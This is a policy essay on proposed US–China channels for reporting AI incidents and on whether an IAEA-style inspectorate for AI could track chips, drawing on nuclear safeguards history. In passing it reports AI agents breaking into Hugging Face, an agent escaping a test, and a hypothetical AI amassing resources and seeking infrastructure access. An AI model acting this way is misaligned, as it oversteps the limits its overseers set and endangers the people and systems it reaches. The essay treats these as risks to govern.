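The United States and China already have several crisis lines, but Chinese officials have often left calls on them unanswered, as *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes. Anyone who proposes a new line for AI has to explain why Chinese officials would be more likely to answer it.

### Two proposals

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, asks for either a dedicated line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Christian Ruhl manages a fund that works on global catastrophic risks, and his plan covers both military and civilian systems. He gives two examples of when a government might use the line:

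- An American autonomous military system malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military tells its Chinese counterpart that whatever the system is doing, nobody intended it.
- China learns that an advanced AI system from a laboratory in a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China contacts Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together.

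The South China Sea example resembles Johnson's hotline message about the planes sent to the *Liberty*, because in both the sender is explaining its own equipment. The stock-market example is much more demanding because neither government controls the laboratory. The call would only begin a joint operation that the two governments would have to improvise.

Ruhl also suggests an agreement modelled on the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which committed the United States and the Soviet Union to warn each other about nuclear accidents and certain missile launches. An AI version could require notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI. Exchanging these notices would give both sides practice communicating, but each would also learn how fast its rival was advancing.

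Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, provisionally recommend a lighter scheme in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Notification would be voluntary, and neither government would take on enforceable commitments.

The trigger for using the hotline would be a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Examples include thieves stealing a frontier model's weights and spreading them across the world, and a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries. Gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance, would not count.

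One proposed option is for the State Department to send the American messages, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. China's foreign ministry would send the Chinese messages, with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. The messages would contain technical facts about the incident and would not assign responsibility, share intelligence or argue about AI policy. Officials would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working.

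The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 probably would not have met this high threshold, because it did not call for a large-scale emergency response. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a lower one, saying that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A lower threshold would give officials more practice, but it could also make an urgent warning harder to notice among minor ones.

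Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. But in the first hours of an incident, when a message would be most useful, nobody may know whether a state was behind it.

### Which lines exist already?

The presidents of the two countries have had a secure telephone link since 1998. Their defence ministries agreed on a separate Defense Telephone Link in February 2008 and added video in 2015. A hotline on cybercrime followed in 2016. Freeman and McFarland describe what happened in several crises:

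| Year | Crisis | American attempt to make contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US Navy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The vessel acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them; nobody seems to have used the defence link |
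| 2020 | Chinese officers feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | Milley and the defense secretary could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China refused the defense secretary's call on the defence link |

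Karson and Koh say calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in 2001, while Freeman and McFarland mention only the ambassador's call and its 12-hour delay. They may be describing different attempts.

These cases show that China has several times declined to talk in the very situations for which the Americans wanted the lines. They don't give a reliable failure rate, because most crisis communication is secret, as Ruhl points out, and a refused call is more likely to be reported than a call that quietly settled something.

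The defence link succeeded in 2020 partly because unofficial contacts between Chinese and American experts had helped alert the US defence establishment to China's fears, so Milley knew there was something to correct. American leaders had no such warning about Soviet fears during the Able Archer exercise of 1983.

### Why do Chinese officials not answer?

Part of the explanation is how the Chinese government makes decisions. According to Freeman and McFarland, information in the Chinese system flows mainly downwards, and officials below the top have little authority to make decisions. Those who deal directly with a foreign government could also face charges of foreign influence. They therefore avoid speaking to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days or longer.

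Freeman and McFarland think Chinese leaders also have strategic reasons for silence. They describe a belief in Beijing that crisis lines, like seatbelts for speeding drivers, make it safer for the United States to send ships and planes close to China. Chinese military writers also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick reassurance would give up some of that advantage.

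Chinese scholars put more weight on the imbalance between the two countries. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects that ability, ahead of reassurance. The Chinese government tends to blame the political relationship. After the balloon incident, its defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

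Other Chinese commentators are more favourable. Ruhl cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who has praised the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for managing rivalry. In October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for firm rules on AI incidents in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two governments would agree on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. These rules would be stricter than the voluntary American scheme. The commentary drew on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese side of the talks, though it does not commit Beijing to anything.

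The objection about seatbelts applies less to AI than to naval patrols, because an agent's escape from a test is not a policy that China wants to deter, and warning Beijing about it would not legitimise anything. The objection about the imbalance of power applies better to AI, because the United States leads there too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The habit of waiting for the leadership would affect an AI channel as much as any other.

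A text channel might get around that habit. Ruhl has suggested one that lets the recipient confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying, and Freeman and McFarland think this would allow a junior Chinese official to respond without committing the government. It would work well for a warning, which the recipient only has to read, but someone in Beijing would still need permission to answer a question from Washington, such as whether an intrusion came from a Chinese laboratory.

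### What have the two governments agreed?

After Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in 2023, their officials held a first meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, which went badly. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. The two presidents nevertheless agreed in Peru that November that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

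Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Then Anthropic, an American developer, announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. The announcement alarmed officials on both sides, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel before the May summit. According to Karson and Koh, China's foreign ministry announced after the summit that the governments would set up a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups.

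The first session of the dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would establish a channel for incidents, and China published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

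| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about SI incidents | Communication about AI incidents |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the difference between the American and Chinese versions is probably one of wording. If the term had its usual meaning of AI far more capable than people, the American version would be much narrower than the Chinese one. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

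The gaps the two versions share are more serious. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the governments would share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu similarly asked how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

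Later statements added little. On 10 November Bessent described a direct channel for warning of serious AI incidents and said that the dialogue would also include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this agreement.

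The two governments had set the next exchange for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. By then, the governments had agreed to create a channel but had not published rules for using it.

The link with trade creates another risk. Karson and Koh wanted civilian agencies to run the channel, partly because China has cut military contacts to show displeasure. But political disputes could also disrupt the Treasury's trade talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The trade truce also faces a deadline in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If the truce broke down, Beijing might suspend the AI dialogue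 along with the trade talks, which could also close the incident channel.

### Would a message be sent in time, and believed?

A government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government might well have heard from the victim before the US government heard from OpenAI. The first message on the hotline would then have been a question from China that the State Department could not answer.

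Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that poor domestic reporting could cause confusion, but they don't want to wait for it to improve, because a channel takes time to negotiate. It seems reasonable to develop the reporting rules and the channel at the same time. Even a strict reporting law would not help with an incident that the developer has not noticed.

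An accident can also look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking. An assurance alone would prove little, since a government that had ordered the intrusion would send the same one. In 1967, by contrast, the Soviet Union could use its ships to check what Johnson said about his carriers.

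The closest equivalent for AI is technical detail, like the records that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared after the breach. One government could tell the other which internet addresses its runaway agents were using, which passwords they had stolen and when they had got in. The recipient could compare this with its own logs and shut the agents out. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to send such a message, because it would lose its access. The message would therefore be much better evidence of an accident than a denial would be, though not proof.

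That is also the information a government would most want to keep secret. An explanation of how the agents got in could reveal a software flaw that nobody else knew about, or show how capable the model was. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A government gives up less by sharing such information when the other country is the victim, because that country already has some of the evidence.

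Stolen weights are the hardest case. If criminals had copied an American frontier model, a warning might help China defend itself against them, but Chinese intelligence would also learn that a copy was in circulation and worth looking for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. An American official who shared that view would probably hesitate to send the warning. Karson and Koh include theft by third parties among the shared risks that the channel should cover, but under a voluntary scheme each government could stay silent.

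If a hotline's main purpose is to prevent retaliation, it does not have to be as fast as AI agents, which can act within seconds, far faster than leaders can exchange messages. People usually take hours or days to decide whether to retaliate. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. In an incident like that, an hour's delay would be tolerable, but the 48 hours' notice that the Defense Telephone Link requires for a call would not.

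This argument fails if governments let software choose the response. Ruhl warns that military AI could speed up a war until humans can no longer control it. The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would help if both armed forces followed it, because a warning is useful only if a person can still change the decision.

### Does a cheap channel have to help only once?

Karson and Koh answer doubts about the channel by arguing that voluntary notification is one of the cheapest tools available to either government, and that it is better to set up a channel before a crisis than to improvise during one. On this view, a channel that failed in nine crises but prevented a war in the tenth would be well worth having. The success of 2020 gives that hope some basis, since China listened to American reassurances when it feared an attack.

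The argument is sound about money, but a channel can have other drawbacks. China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as Karson and Koh say it has done with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried, so that neither sees the channel as a favour to the other. Alarm over Mythos in both capitals suggests that this was becoming more likely in 2026, although such worries can fade.

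The channel could also do harm if American officials came to depend on it. Freeman and McFarland support continued negotiation but warn against assuming that China will answer in a crisis. Silence could make an AI incident more dangerous. If Washington asked about an intrusion and heard nothing, some officials might take the silence as an admission of guilt, even if Chinese leaders had just not decided what to say yet.

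An automatic receipt would reduce this danger a little, and frequent test messages would reduce it more, because each side would learn how long the other normally takes to reply. Tests sent during a quarrel over Taiwan or chips would be the most informative, because China has tended to break off contact at those times.

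## Why can nuclear inspectors count what matters?

A government that receives a reassurance over a hotline has to check it itself, as Moscow did using its ships in 1967. The IAEA does this kind of checking for many governments. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to see whether a country is keeping its promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They can look for specific materials, because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

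The IAEA began as a bargain to share nuclear technology and gained most of its inspection powers later. An earlier and much more ambitious American plan had failed, partly because its designers did not believe that inspection alone could work.

### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, how the world might control atomic energy. Its main technical adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He wrote most of the committee's report, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos.

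The committee first tried to design an inspection system, then gave up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, officially the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), concluded that inspection could not reasonably be the main safeguard while each nation ran its own atomic industry. Rival nations would all have legal plants that brought them close to a bomb, and inspectors could not police the competition between them.

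To take dangerous work away from national governments, the committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants and license the harmless ones. This would also have made violations much easier to recognise. Under the version that went to the United Nations, a government would break the rules simply by having its own enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

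That version was the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented it on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council would be able to veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". An Australian minister cabled home Baruch's terms, under which the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls and punishments were in operation (Evatt, in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*).

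The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks (Smith, 1946). The Americans feared that without inspections the Soviet Union would build a bomb in secret, which it was already trying to do. The talks stalled, and the UN commission in charge of them dissolved in 1949.

A fairer American offer might also have failed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

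### A bargain to share technology

President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal was easier to accept. It offered civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to use it for weapons, and the IAEA, which began work in 1957, did not take over mines or plants. Besides the political reasons, Summerscales gives a practical one: by the 1950s uranium ore had turned out to be more abundant than experts had thought in 1946, so controlling every mine was no longer realistic.

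*Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* quotes the agency's mandate under its founding treaty, the Statute, to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The Statute also provides for safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, inspection and monitoring. Early safeguards covered only particular items, such as a reactor or fuel shipment that a country had received on condition that inspectors could check it. The same country could run a second reactor without inspections.

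American lawmakers did not expect much from these checks. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), in slides critical of the agency, summarises congressional hearings of 1957 and 1958. Witnesses expected inspectors to notice a diversion to military use only some time after it happened, and thought up to 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

Röhrlich argues that governments chose the tools of control they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The compromise did not stop every country that accepted peaceful nuclear help from later building weapons, and Summerscales counts India and Pakistan among those that did.

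The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, made inspection much broader. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and accepted safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, under agreements known as full-scope or comprehensive. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons, and each later offered the agency a list of civilian sites it could inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and still have agreements that cover only particular items.

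The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but its most thorough inspections take place in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. It has never had to police the nuclear competition between the superpowers, a task the 1946 committee thought inspection alone could not accomplish.

### Why is the material a chokepoint?

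Nuclear weapons need fissile material, meaning certain forms of uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile form, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent.

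Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor is running. To extract it, a reprocessing plant must dissolve the used fuel, which is so radioactive that workers must handle it from behind heavy shielding. Both routes to a bomb therefore require specialised plants that most countries do not have. This makes fissile material a chokepoint, a scarce input that every bomb-maker needs and that others can watch or withhold. Advocates of an IAEA for AI hope that computer chips could be a similar chokepoint.

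Knowledge of how to build a bomb is much harder to contain, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Summerscales, points out that no amount of it will produce a weapon without uranium. Inspectors also pay little attention to ore. Under a comprehensive agreement, the full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

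A determined government may need less equipment to make nuclear weapons material than the size of commercial plants suggests. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, cites estimates by Marvin Miller of MIT for a centrifuge plant that could produce 25 kg of 90-per-cent-enriched uranium a year. The plant would occupy about 500 square metres, roughly the area of two tennis courts, use less than 100 kilowatts of power and release very little into the air. Cochran also cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a country could build a crude reprocessing plant in four to six months and have its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later.

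The chokepoint works best for plants that inspectors already know about. But a secret plant still needs buildings, machinery and uranium, and any of these may reveal it.

### How much is enough for a bomb?

Inspectors need to know how small a loss they should worry about. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

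The IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Cochran compares these estimates with the agency's goals for detecting a diversion:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
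| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the quantities are far too large. His organisation proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, because a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about 1 kg of plutonium. A country building its first bomb would probably need several times as much, so the official figure is less unreasonable for such countries. Even so, it is a planning figure, and a smaller loss could still be dangerous.

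The first row of the table also shows that a government that diverted plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. The short estimate for making the parts seems realistic. Cochran estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

### Why is accounting not enough?

Material accounting works like a shop's stock-taking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg. Its books show that 120 kg should remain. If the staff measure only 117 kg, the plant has 3 kg of "material unaccounted for".

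At an ordinary power reactor the difference should be zero, because fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. But a reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Some sticks to the equipment, some leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong, so the difference is almost never exactly zero.

In a large plant, these small errors can hide enough plutonium for several bombs. Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures its stock once a year. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent when such a plant balances its books. This is one standard deviation, so the result should fall within 1 per cent of the truth about two times in three. The rest is arithmetic:

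- One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.
- To keep the chance of a false alarm down to 5 per cent, inspectors have to disregard any shortfall smaller than 1.645 × 80 kg, which is about 132 kg.
- They would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion only if the government took about twice that amount, 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.
- If it took just 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

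Miller made much the same calculation for Japan's Rokkasho plant in 1990 and got 246 kg, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

Measuring the stock every month, with the same 1 per cent error, would reduce the uncertainty to less than 7 kg for each month. But a full count is expensive because the operator has to clear out the equipment, and a patient government could still take a little each month.

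Inspectors therefore combine accounting with other methods. They seal containers so that they can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. As long as the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also look for tricks, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material that the government has borrowed from another plant for the inspection. Since the mid-1990s they have wiped surfaces inside enrichment plants to collect stray particles, which can reveal that uranium was enriched to a higher level than declared.

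These methods make a diversion much riskier, though they do not always settle a discrepancy quickly. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator believed the missing plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken at least 8 kg. The agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million and took until late 1996, when the operator said less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for.

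Accounting helped uncover a leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant in 2005, but only about eight months after it began. A broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The department that kept the nuclear accounts gave the first warning, since several of the safety instruments were faulty. If an accidental loss of more than twenty significant quantities can go unnoticed for that long, a deliberate one might too.

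### What did inspectors miss in Iraq and North Korea?

Early safeguards mainly checked the plants that a country had declared. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, they were meant to detect only one route to a bomb, the diversion of nuclear material from those plants.

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They checked the declared material there and had no routine right to search the other buildings.

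The discovery led to the biggest reform in the IAEA's history. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and give inspectors access to suspect sites at short notice, as the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* describes. But acceptance is voluntary, and Lyman notes that even the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every hidden plant.

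In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The government refused the inspectors access to two sites that might have shown whether it had. After a decade of threats, negotiations and a deal that broke down, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

That failure led to no remedy comparable to the Additional Protocol. The NPT still lets a member leave with three months' notice, so a country can build up its nuclear industry with the help that membership brings, then withdraw.

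### Iran since June 2025

Iran began a secret nuclear programme that whistleblowers exposed in the early 2000s. Inspections, sanctions and long negotiations led to a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted extensive inspections and a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

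The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Israel's attack also prevented the inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reported that in November 2026 inspectors had still never seen the plant and the agency did not know exactly where it was.

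The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then, or said what happened to the highly enriched uranium. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

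In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access at a council meeting in October. By November he was suggesting gradual steps. In that month's report, he acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but said the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

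The IAEA has lacked continuity of knowledge for about a year and a half, so its earlier measurements no longer show what uranium Iran has or where it is. Iran has not necessarily diverted the uranium, and some of it may be buried under rubble. If Iran let the inspectors back in, they would have to find the material and measure it all again.

After 1991, the IAEA could ask for wider powers to find what Iraq had hidden. Wider powers would help it less in Iran, where it already has a legal right to inspect declared material but cannot exercise that right.

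### Finding a violation and stopping it

The IAEA cannot punish a country. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the agency can report a violation to the Security Council, and the council or individual governments then decide what to do. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a punishment to protect itself or a friend. Baruch expected this problem and wanted to abolish the veto over punishments, but the permanent members kept it. In an example Wasil gives, the organisation that inspects for chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the council.

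The speed of detection also matters. Cochran argues that even if inspectors detected a diversion within a month, the agency would hardly have time to write a report and have its board alert the Security Council before the government finished its bomb parts. A warning helps most while a country is still building up its capacity, which is why the 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb.

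Reliable findings do not prevent a war either. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* observes that almost nobody disputed the agency's main conclusions about Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel seem to have disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors can measure enrichment much more easily than intentions. In 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He was right, but the United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

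In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson nevertheless count the IAEA and the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons among the most successful cases of international control over a new technology. They credit the agency's independence and technical skill, and cite ElBaradei's stand as an example. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them.

Inspections probably deserve part of the credit, because a government considering cheating has to weigh the risk of being caught. But the IAEA itself describes this deterrent effect as essentially impossible to quantify. Many countries also had other reasons not to build the bomb, including its cost and the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. For those countries, inspections were mainly a way to prove to suspicious neighbours that they were keeping a promise they already wanted to keep.

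## Does AI have anything that inspectors could count?

Nuclear inspectors keep track of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. People who want a similar agency for AI usually suggest that its inspectors track computer chips, which they could count. Trained models would be much harder to track, because anyone with access can copy them. Developers also need fewer chips each year to train a model of a given ability.

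### Who has asked for an IAEA for AI?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict how developers secured and released their models. Projects below that level would need no licence or audit. The three thought tracking compute and electricity use might make the scheme workable.

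National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a reactor may start operating. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Altman has also suggested an AI version of one such regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Others soon made the same comparison. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed a watchdog like the IAEA in 2023, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example, but in July 2026 he proposed a national body. ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) describes it as an organisation of technical experts that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee.

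Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted common standards for testing models and a way for governments to verify each other's commitments, as Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reported. Verification is the IAEA's main job, but in these accounts neither man asked for a new inspectorate. At the same meeting, the United States opposed any global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

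Altman was more explicit in private. In October he told OpenAI's staff about three ways of developing AI safely that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he favoured an international body like the IAEA, but he also said that OpenAI could not afford to lose ground to its competitors.

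These proposals use one name for up to four different jobs:

- Setting standards. About 400 scientists asked in October 2026 for an international body that would write rules for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).
- Inspecting. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants inspectors to visit the largest data centres and audit the models there. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why only Britain and the United States should get the assurance that comes from testing frontier models inside the companies.
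- Enforcing. The IAEA leaves punishment to governments and the Security Council, whereas OpenAI's proposal of 2023 would have let the agency itself restrict a model's release.
- Sharing benefits. RSIS suggests training and other help for countries that are behind in AI, much as the IAEA helps its members with civilian nuclear technology.

An agency could write standards or run training courses without counting anything, but inspectors need something they can check. Enforcement depends on inspections, because governments are unlikely to punish a violation that nobody can establish. A politician who supports an "IAEA for AI" may have only standards or only enforcement in mind.

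### Why chips?

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Even critics of the nuclear comparison, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, accept this (*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

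Brundage thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. This comparison somewhat overstates how much easier it would be, because the nine powers own finished weapons, and their closest counterparts in AI are the companies and governments with enough chips to train a frontier model. Still, an agency could start a register of chips at a handful of factories.

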